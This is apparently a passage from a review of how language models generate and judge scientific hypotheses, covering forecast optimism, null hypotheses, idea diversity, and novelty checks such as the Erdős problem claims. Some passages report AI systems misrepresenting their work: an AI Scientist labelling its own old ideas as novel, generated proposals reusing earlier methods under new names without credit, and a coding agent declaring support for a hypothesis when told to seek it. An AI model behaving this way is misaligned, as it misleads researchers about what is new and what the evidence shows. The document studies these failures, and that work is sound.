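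That result would not by itself show optimism. Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each a 40 per cent chance of success. The forecasts are correct on average, even though all 60 failures were given a 40 per cent chance. They would be optimistic if their average were above 40 per cent. Lee also proposes measuring how well the models rank the trials, but a ranking score cannot detect optimism.

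No published study seems to have run this test on whether trials succeed. In the closest study, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models how likely each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials was to be completed. 75.4 per cent were completed. The models' average forecasts were all too low, ranging from 65.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5.

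But a trial that finishes and finds the drug useless still counts as completed, and lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason in only 16 per cent of the stopped trials in Fezzi's data.

The models had also memorised many of the trials. Given only the design, they returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of them. Their recall was biased towards failure, since 30 to 53 per cent of the trials that a model recalled as stopped had finished. This bias may explain some of the low forecasts.

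Fezzi's other findings would help anyone who runs Lee's test. The registry replaces a trial's planned enrolment with the number of patients who actually enrolled, which is usually low if the trial stopped early. The current record therefore reveals part of the outcome, so the test should use the record as first registered. Leaving out trials that a model could remember also lowers the scores substantially. The four models' ranking scores were 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the older trials.

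Cho and Koshiyama (2026) report in *OptimismBench* that 14 of 16 models are optimistic about ordinary situations such as passing an exam. Their method does not support this. They ask for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, then add the two and subtract 100. They call a positive score optimistic. A model that puts success at 60 per cent and failure at 50 per cent scores +10, but so does a model that puts success at 50 per cent and failure at 60 per cent.

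Simulated experiments provide better evidence that language models predict effects too often. Some researchers have models play the participants in a study before recruiting people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that these simulations tend to overestimate effects, and that they often produce significant results for designs that yielded none with human participants. A researcher who screens hypotheses this way could easily mistake a true null for a promising effect.

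*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy poorly. This was confidence in their answers, though, and an answer could be that the experiment would fail. On EDB-Bio, the leading models gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low. Whether models expect too much success therefore seems to depend on the task, and no one has tested the case that matters most here, predicting whether a new treatment will work.

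### Training on failed reactions

Models that predict chemical reactions learn mostly from reactions that worked, because chemists rarely publish failed ones. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on failed reactions improves predictions. They started with a model trained on reactions from US patents to predict the product of a given set of chemicals, then trained it further on a narrow class of reactions. In one of these reactions, bromine could attach to a molecule in several places, but only one product was correct.

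The first method fine-tuned the model on successful reactions only. The second trained a classifier to distinguish the successes from 748 failures, then used reinforcement learning to reward the main model for predictions that the classifier judged successful. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the product of a successful reaction.

| Method | 22 successes | 220 successes |
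|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with failures | 58.6% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve the original model, while the method that used failures added almost 4 percentage points. With 220 successes, simple fine-tuning was clearly better. Failures therefore partly made up for a shortage of successes, but 198 more successes helped far more than the 748 failures. On data from real laboratory screening, the advantage of the method that used failures was 1 to 4 points.

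Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that worked, so their results do not show that the model became better at predicting failure. The results are even weaker evidence that a general language model would propose more null hypotheses after reading about failed studies.

### Asking for nulls and supplying failures

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for null hypotheses. For each effect it proposes, the model could give the best argument that the effect is absent, the smallest effect that would matter, and a design for a study large enough to rule out an effect of that size. Asking for the argument should discourage trivial null hypotheses like the one about eye colour.

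Bao and colleagues did not try such a prompt. They doubt that prompting will be enough, but their evidence comes from a different task, in which LLM judges hardly changed their scores when told to use the extremes of the scale.

Some indirect evidence supports asking models for hypotheses that predict no effect. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a classic psychology puzzle. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and tests the guess by proposing three more numbers. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6 and the rule is "increasing". A model that guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10 and 12 will be told that they fit, and will keep its wrong guess. Testing 1, 2 and 3 would expose the mistake. The models mostly chose tests that fitted their guess.

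Jhaveri and colleagues then prompted the models either to test numbers that were opposite to the last ones in some respect or to work out two complementary rules at once. Average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent, which matches the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that did not, the first prompt raised success from 19 to 25 per cent and the second lowered it to 13 per cent. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73 to 78 per cent. Unlike a drug trial, every test in this puzzle is free and gives a certain answer at once.

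Another remedy is to put records of failed studies in the model's input. Lee proposes comparing forecasts made with no extra records, with related successes, with related failures, with both, and with both plus the cause of each failure. Lee expects successes alone to make the forecasts worse. Listing the causes should help, because a study that failed because of a bad method provides little evidence about its hypothesis. Lee has not collected any data, so there is less evidence for this remedy than for asking for rival hypotheses.

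Generating hypotheses that predict no effect also depends on records of failed experiments, most of which are not public. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends electronic laboratory notebooks, which store failed reactions in the same format as successful ones. Until such records are common, a user can at least give the model the published failures, which for tarvidol are the two null results in mice.

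## Generating hypotheses beyond popular topics and framings

A system that proposes null hypotheses can still give a researcher little choice if nearly all its hypotheses concern the same few topics. Suppose a system returns three hypotheses about Parkinson's disease, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true. If they concern unrelated causes, the chance that at least one is true is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). If all three assume that inflammation drives the disease, they will probably be true or false together, and the chance is closer to 10 per cent.

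### Breadth, distance and popularity

People discussing narrowness often confuse three properties of a set of ideas. Breadth is how much the ideas differ from one another, distance is how much they differ from the papers in the model's input, and popularity is how many researchers already work on their topics. If the input papers all concern an obscure enzyme, twenty hypotheses about that enzyme would have little breadth or distance, but their topic would be unpopular. If the model instead proposed twenty different well-studied causes of Parkinson's disease, its hypotheses would have plenty of breadth and distance, but every topic would be popular.

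Researchers usually measure breadth and distance with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with similar content get similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are identical and near 0 if the texts have little in common. Tang and Yang subtract this similarity from 1 to get the distance between two ideas, and define breadth as the average distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area. Three ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would have a breadth of 0.5. They measure how far an idea moves from its starting papers by comparing its embedding with the average of those papers' embeddings. Measuring popularity requires other data, such as a count of the papers on each topic.

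Embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) shows this with ideas for improving fitness. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but they worded it differently, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Models word their ideas more uniformly than people do, so embeddings can exaggerate how similar the models' ideas are. Most embedding models would probably also place "tarvidol slows Parkinson's disease" and "tarvidol does not slow Parkinson's disease" close together, even though the two hypotheses predict different results.

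### 219,655 ideas from five agent designs

Tang and Yang ran the largest test of breadth and distance. They identified 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power, by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. From these they drew 11,520 sets of five related papers and gave the titles and abstracts to five agent designs. The simplest design was a single prompt. The other four, which could also search for more papers, were versions of the AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Co-Scientist and Agent Laboratory, the last of which has a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" discuss a research plan. Every prompt included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's specified an idea "unlike anything seen before".

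Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the runs, all of them starting from 2022 papers.

To reduce differences in style, Tang and Yang had one model extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, and embedded only the extracted text. The 219,655 ideas were less broad than the human papers from the same areas. They were also closer to the starting papers than were later human papers that cited at least one starting paper.

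| Source | Breadth | Distance from starting papers | Share of next year's frequent topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

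The AI ideas had less breadth than the human papers in every field except mathematics. Even in mathematics, the AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's topics.

Breadth and distance need separate measures because ideas can all move far from the starting papers in much the same direction. Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, almost as far as the human follow-up work, but were the most similar to one another.

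The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in distance. A later paper may cite one of the five starting papers only for a dataset or a technique, in which case it will naturally lie far from all five. The systems were also told to build on the papers, and many seem to have done so by blending them. For example, given five papers on machine learning for networks of linked items, ResearchAgent proposed "PolyWalk-LR", which combines techniques from four of them. A blend of several papers tends to lie nearer the middle of a research area than any one of them, which would lower breadth as well as distance. Tang and Yang used five papers because the models in most of the designs could not take in much more text. Results might differ for a current system that reads hundreds.

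The AI ideas' lower coverage of the "frontier" doesn't show that models crowd into popular areas. Tang and Yang define a field's frontier as the top 10 per cent of keywords by frequency in the next year's papers, so it consists of topics that were popular a year later. A system that proposed only neglected topics would score badly, so lower coverage could even mean that models favour less popular areas. It may also follow partly from the AI ideas' lower breadth, since similar ideas tend to repeat the same keywords.

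Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The AI ideas scored lower than human work overall, although GPT-5.4's were level with it. This estimate adds little evidence, because among human papers its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155.

Tang and Yang found that only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas contained a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 per cent introduced a new method. If this pattern held, a system given papers on inflammation in Parkinson's disease would keep proposing tests of whether less inflammation slows the disease, with a different drug or measurement. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences. Tang and Yang give no matching figure for human follow-up papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question.

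### Why reasoning models looked as varied as human authors

Bao and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested 26 models on proposing null hypotheses. The 19 models that answered without first reasoning at length proposed similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models, which included o3 and DeepSeek R1, proposed more varied hypotheses, whose diversity did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

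To measure diversity, Bao and colleagues subtracted the embedding of each paper's background and puzzle from the embedding of the hypothesis, which leaves the direction in which the hypothesis departs from the puzzle. They reduced these directions to two or three dimensions and measured how widely each model's hypotheses spread. The advantage of reasoning models held with a second embedding model, with three ways of reducing the dimensions, and on journal articles from 2026.

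Bao and colleagues' results probably differ from Tang and Yang's for several reasons, and the most important may be who chose the question. Bao and colleagues took each puzzle from a different human paper, so their test could not reveal whether a model would always study inflammation if it could choose. Tang and Yang's systems could choose their own questions and mostly kept the ones in the starting papers. Both results can be right if models tend to stay with familiar questions but give varied answers to questions set by someone else.

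The models also differed. Most of Tang and Yang's models were small, and Bao and colleagues also found little variety in models that did not reason. But size can't fully explain the low breadth, because GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of Tang and Yang's five models, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Tang and Yang did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

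The measures also differ, because subtracting the puzzle removes the similarity that comes from a shared topic, while Tang and Yang's measure of breadth includes it. A better test would give the same reasoning models both tasks, answering a fixed puzzle and choosing a question from a set of papers, and score the results the same way.

A study of data analysis fits the explanation that the choice of question matters most. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. Codex estimated about 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code about 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly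 matched a human one, but both agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

With the hypothesis and data fixed, the agents tried at least as many methods as people did. But running more analyses doesn't always mean using a wider range of methods. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95 per cent of its runs. Variety also did not stop instructions from swaying the conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates hardly changed.

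### Do models favour popular topics?

A researcher could test for a bias toward popular topics by counting the existing papers close to each generated idea and comparing the counts with those for human ideas, but the available evidence is less direct.

Part of the problem is that language models produce duplicate ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a language model's research ideas with those of experts in natural language processing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* as showing that reviewers can find a model's ideas novel even though the ideas lack variety.

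In a small test of their own, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and had it suggest one research direction for each. They counted two suggestions as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.8, which left 22 distinct directions. Two pairs of researchers had received near-duplicates, and both pairs of suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, which Xu and colleagues describe as a highly cited theme. This is consistent with a preference for popular topics, but four researchers are too few to establish one.

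There is more data on how models judge topics. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to score work on viruses, genes and cells higher than work on surveys, patients and students. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7 per cent of articles in the higher-scoring half and 3.2 per cent in the lower-scoring half.

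The virus papers may have been better, but the second model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research. The two models' scores for the same articles can't both be right, so at least one model is biased. Thelwall studied published papers, but if the same biases affect how models score hypotheses, an LLM judge choosing among twenty ideas about Parkinson's disease might keep the ones about genes and drop a survey of patients.

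The models favour highly cited papers when they suggest references. This could have a similar effect, because a system's ideas tend to stay close to the papers it starts from. None of this evidence shows how strongly the models' own hypotheses favour popular topics.

### How researchers narrow a varied set

Even when a model generates varied hypotheses, people can reduce that variety by choosing which ones to pursue. In a survey by Bao and colleagues, authors were more willing to pursue a hypothesis that resembled the ones in their own paper. They also rated such hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. How likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as how novel they thought it was.

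The estimates imply that raising a hypothesis's similarity to the author's own by 0.2 increases willingness to pursue it by about 0.45 points on a nine-point scale. More than half of this increase (0.26 points) remains when hypotheses are rated equally novel, feasible and probable. The effect is modest for a single hypothesis, but it may influence every choice when a researcher picks three from a list of twenty, and it may influence thousands of researchers in the same way.

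The survey probably overstates this preference because the authors had already carried out their studies. Many had data supporting their own hypothesis and so had good reason to think a similar one was true. A scientist choosing a new project would have less evidence. The authors also knew that a model had written the hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues recorded only their stated willingness, not which projects they went on to pursue.

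Even so, this selection could explain why the scientific literature would narrow even when reasoning models make varied suggestions. Bao and colleagues propose it as one explanation for their data on medicine and social science. They embedded the papers in each field and measured their average distance from the field's centre. In medicine, this distance briefly grew and then shrank after 2022. The centres of both fields also moved faster after that year. Bao and colleagues call these measures coarse, and the end of the surge in COVID-19 research could explain some of the change in medicine.

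### AI use and the range of science

A much larger study found that research using AI covers a smaller range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. In an embedding space, samples of papers using AI covered a region with a "diameter" 4.63 per cent smaller than that of other papers. The contraction appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with scientists engaging 22 per cent less with one another's work.

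Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Each of them therefore had a reason to use AI even if the range of science narrowed.

These results are weak evidence about hypotheses from language models. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI. Hao and colleagues suggest that research using AI concentrates in areas with plenty of data because the methods need it. Some of the contraction may also come from terms that papers using neural networks share and other papers lack. Hao and colleagues' early data on generative AI show a similar pattern.

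*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that individual papers that adopted AI were more novel and more highly cited, though the size of the benefit depended on how researchers used it. Research as a whole could still cover a narrower range of topics, because each of a thousand papers can combine two topics for the first time while the thousand together draw on fewer topics.

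### Ways to get more varied hypotheses

Deng and colleagues give two reasons why a model's ideas converge, and each suggests a different remedy. First, a model draws on one combined store of knowledge in every session, so a hundred fresh sessions tend to return to the same likely ideas. A birdwatcher and a software engineer will propose different fitness products because each draws on a small, personal part of human knowledge. Second, ideas within a session influence one another because the model generates each new idea from the text so far. If the first idea is a device with sensors, the next few probably will be too.

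Deng and colleagues addressed the first cause by giving each session the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a "Zumba-loving college student". This made sessions differ more, but it made the ideas within a session more alike. They addressed the second cause by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and only then expand them. Together, the two methods produced more diverse ideas than people did. They measured diversity by sorting the ideas into categories, which avoids the problem with wording.

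These were fitness products. A researcher studying Parkinson's disease could instead use the personas of an epidemiologist, a geneticist and a sleep specialist, but would need to test separately whether this broadens scientific hypotheses.

Using several models makes the ideas only slightly more diverse. In Tang and Yang's data, pairs of ideas from the same model had an average distance of about 0.55, pairs from different models 0.57, and pairs of human papers 0.60. Mixing models closed less than half of the gap with human papers. Choosing models from different companies may not add much, since Bao and colleagues found that models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that in general creative tasks, better prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but different models still produced similar solutions.

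In Tang and Yang's study, the generated ideas had less breadth than human papers, even with about 74 different sets of starting papers per research area. Varying the starting papers should spread ideas out, because they stay close to what the model reads. But all five papers in a set came from the same area, so the study does not show whether adding papers from distant fields would do more. Letting the system search for papers increased distance from 0.265 to between 0.313 and 0.382, but did not improve coverage of the next year's topics.

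Another remedy is to generate more ideas than necessary and choose a varied subset. Xu and colleagues tested this on 95 AI researchers. Their system, DivAlign, writes a detailed profile of each researcher, generates five directions for each, and has a model score how well every direction fits the researcher. It then selects one direction per researcher by the rule

score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already selected

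Suppose one direction has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to something already on the list, while another has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4. The system picks the second because it scores 0.67 and the first scores 0.62. In the table, a lower similarity means fewer near-duplicates.

| Researcher profile | Directions generated per researcher | Selection | Average similarity to nearest other direction | Fit |
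|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | none | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed | 1 | none | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed | 5 | best fit | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed | 5 | best score under the rule | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Detailed profiles improved fit but not variety. Choosing from five directions and penalising similarity increased variety while barely reducing fit. When Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet and selected on fit alone, the directions became slightly more alike.

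Some of this success follows from the method's design, because the rule minimises much the same embedding similarity that the test measures, and a language model judged the fit. In a more independent check, sixteen AI researchers made 64 blind comparisons and more often preferred DivAlign's sets to those from brief profiles for coverage, distinctness and quality. They did not compare DivAlign with selection on fit alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to their preference.

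Selection also can't add hypotheses that the model never generated. If all twenty hypotheses about Parkinson's disease concern inflammation, the most varied three will too. Models seem to vary their answers more than their questions, so a researcher could first write several questions, for example about inflammation, sleep, gut bacteria and pesticide exposure, and have the system propose hypotheses for each.

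## Judging whether a hypothesis is new

Even a varied set of hypotheses will include some that repeat earlier work. Before paying for a trial, a researcher needs to know whether anyone has already proposed or tested the hypothesis. Many systems rely on an LLM judge to decide this.

A hypothesis is new only relative to some body of prior work at some date. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) counts an idea as new if it contains an element absent from earlier work, combines known elements in a way nobody has tried, or applies them in a new setting. On its five-point scale, a new element earns a 4 or 5, while a new combination or setting earns a 3. A trial of tarvidol in Parkinson's patients would score a 3 as a new setting, because the published tests used mice. Two people who have read the same papers can therefore disagree about whether an idea is new if only one of them counts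 new combinations.

A hypothesis can also look new because the people who tested it didn't publish their results. Suppose none of the 20 laboratories had published their tarvidol results. Even a perfect search would find nothing, and the hypothesis would look new. Because of publication bias, ideas that look untested will include a disproportionate number that were tested and failed.

### Two kinds of error

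A judge can accept an old idea as new or reject a new one as old. Accepting an old idea wastes money on a study that someone has already done and may deny the earlier researchers credit. Wrongly rejecting a new idea is harder to notice because nobody goes on to test it.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are new, and a judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the new ideas and 80 per cent of the old ones. The judge passes 40 of the new ideas and rejects the other 10, but it also passes 190 of the 950 old ones. Only 40 of the 230 ideas it passes are new, a positive predictive value of 17 per cent.

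| New ideas among 1,000 | Judge | New ideas passed | Old ideas passed | Share of passed ideas that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Right 80% of the time | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 50 | Right 95% of the time | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |
| 200 | Right 80% of the time | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | Right 80% of the time | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 50 | Rejects only 10 ideas, all of them old | 50 | 940 | 5% |

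Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge identifies new ideas. If 50 of 1,000 ideas are new, a judge that calls every idea old is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all 50. Anyone choosing a judge needs its separate error rates on new and old ideas, and a rough estimate of how many of the ideas are new.

### Old solutions to Erdős problems

Mathematics offers a clear example of the first error, because software can check whether a proof is correct but not whether someone has already published it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists more than 1,000 of them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

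Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, and the post was taken down.

The claim had become stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had accurately written that GPT-5 identified 10 problems "listed as open". Weil's post changed this to "previously unsolved". A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which has a chapter by Sellke, correctly described the work as locating published solutions. Finding these solutions was still useful, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others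 had already solved.

Similar mistakes followed. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Problem 333 and claimed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports. In January 2026 a model proved Problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A search limited to research papers could easily miss an exam question.

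GPT-5.2 and the proof system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 that same month. A volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one may still exist, because no search can rule it out.

Mid-2026 counts from a community register, reproduced in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), give a rough idea of how often such results turn out to be old. About 60 entries describe solutions that AI produced without significant human help and for which nobody has identified comparable literature. About 25 describe solutions for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the results that at first had no known precedent turned out to have one, and the share may rise as people keep searching. In a separate project, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems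 listed as open and resolved 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new solutions and nine as forgotten ones, while *From Solvers to Research* counts five and eight.

Models have also produced results that are certainly new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had worked on it and most believed it, so they are very unlikely to have missed an earlier disproof. Most hypotheses from a research agent concern questions that few people follow, so an overlooked precedent is much more likely.

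### How automatic checks work

The simplest check is a keyword search. Software turns the idea into search terms, sends them to an index, and treats the idea as new if no close match comes back. The search fails when the earlier paper uses different words, so its mistakes are usually old ideas labeled as new.

Software can use embedding distance to catch some reworded ideas. It labels an idea new if the idea's embedding is farther than a set threshold from those of existing papers. But a claim and its negation have very similar embeddings, so the software might reject the hypothesis that tarvidol does not slow Parkinson's disease as a duplicate of papers proposing that it does.

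Embedding distance can also make a dull idea look original. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with the questions behind real papers. GPT-5.5's questions were slightly less similar to the background papers (an embedding similarity of 0.59, against 0.61 for the real questions), yet experts found many of them narrow and too closely tied to those papers. Bao and colleagues tested embedding distance, shared word sequences and several measures of how improbable a text is under a language model on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated for novelty. Each measure picked the more novel hypothesis only about half the time.

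An LLM judge can score one idea at a time or choose the more novel of two. When choosing between two, the judge doesn't have to decide how much novelty is enough, but its choice can't show that both ideas are old. A tournament of such comparisons, like the one in Co-Scientist, has the same limitation.

The most elaborate checks combine an LLM judge with retrieval. Si and colleagues built one such system for their comparison of model and expert ideas. A model writes search queries until it has collected 100 papers or finished ten rounds. It then picks the ten most relevant papers and compares the proposal with each. If any is substantially similar, the system discards the proposal. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that this step removes only about 1 per cent of proposals, much like the judge in the last row of the table.

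The AI Scientist's check works in a similar way. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran an early version with GPT-4o on energy-efficient recommender systems. It labelled all ten of its own ideas as novel, including micro-batching, an established technique that processes training data in very small groups. It also labelled as novel two ideas that they had supplied and knew were not new. One of these was "e-fold cross-validation", and papers using that exact name were available in Semantic Scholar, the index that the system searches. Beel and colleagues blame the reliance on keywords, but a keyword search should have found those papers, so the queries or the comparison must also have failed. The test covers only 12 ideas, and in earlier trials the same system had occasionally labelled an idea as not novel.

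### Old methods under new names

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that generated research documents copied earlier work, and to look for the source. The 50 documents included ten papers from the AI Scientist, four published example proposals from Si and colleagues' system, and 36 new proposals from that system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score of 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three papers without credit.

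After the experts had named the source papers, Gupta and Pruthi asked those papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent). The share rises to 36 per cent if the six cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors are included.

One of the examples published by Si and colleagues was a proposal for "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each part of the proposal matched a part of a 2023 paper under a different name. For instance, the proposal used "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly the items in a network are connected. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match, as they were scoring novelty and feasibility and did not suspect copying.

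Experts who are told to find copying may find too much of it. Judging from the published counts, source authors lowered six of the 18 scores they checked to below 4. If they had also lowered a third of the unconfirmed scores to below 4, about 32 per cent of the documents would count as copied. The source authors may themselves have been too ready to see their own work in a proposal. More importantly, no one searched human proposals for copying in the same way, so the study cannot show that models copy more than people do.

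The experts' scores also show how much the base rate depends on the definition of novelty. They rated 4 per cent of the documents completely original, close to the 5 per cent in the worked example. Another 28 per cent were mostly novel, and 32 per cent were fairly similar to earlier methods but had no exact match. A researcher who accepts everything short of clear copying would therefore count 64 per cent as new.

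Gupta and Pruthi then tested how well software detects copies. They had GPT-4o reword 480 published papers into proposals designed to avoid detection, then gave the proposals to two models under three conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 89% caught | 89% caught |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51% caught | 69% caught |
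| The proposal only | 1% caught | 33% caught |

The models usually recognised a copied proposal when given the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. If they recognised copies equally well after a search, they must have found the right paper only about 58 per cent of the time for Claude and 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin detected no copies in a smaller sample of 36 proposals.

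Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the results do not show how many original ideas the models would have rejected. Both models are also old. But a better model still needs the right paper in its input, and an idea that draws on three papers is harder to trace than a reworded version of one.

### LLM judges seldom call an idea old

Schopf and Färber tested whether models can recognise a lack of novelty when they have the relevant papers. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a novelty score from 1 ("not novel") to 5, based on the reviewers' scores. They gave each idea to seven models, along with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. Schopf and Färber kept an idea only if they could trace the reviewers' reasons to the idea itself or to those abstracts, so missing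 papers probably do not explain the models' errors.

No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved one. Most of their scores were 3s and 4s. GPT-5 did best, with an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five scores. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the ideas that deserve a given score and is usually right when it gives that score.

Schopf and Färber point out that the models were typically off by only about one point. But a judge that gave every idea a 3 would be off by 0.86 points on average, which is better than GPT-5's 0.93. That judge's average F1 would be about 10, lower than GPT-5's, so GPT-5 was extracting some information, though not much.

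The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They covered most of the known elements that the reviewers had mentioned and rarely invented any. A user may therefore learn more from a model's list of which elements appear in earlier papers than from its score.

Bao and colleagues found the same pattern outside machine learning. They gave three LLM judges the rating instructions that scientists had received in their survey. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any rated quality, so each judge's scores accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' scores.

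The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than those of the papers' authors. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists in the survey rated only the models' hypotheses, so these scores alone do not prove that the judges were wrong.

Sinhahajari and colleagues compared LLM judges with experts using their benchmark, RQ-Bench, which has 1,434 research questions reconstructed from published computer science papers. Models read the earlier work that influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether the real paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

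| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

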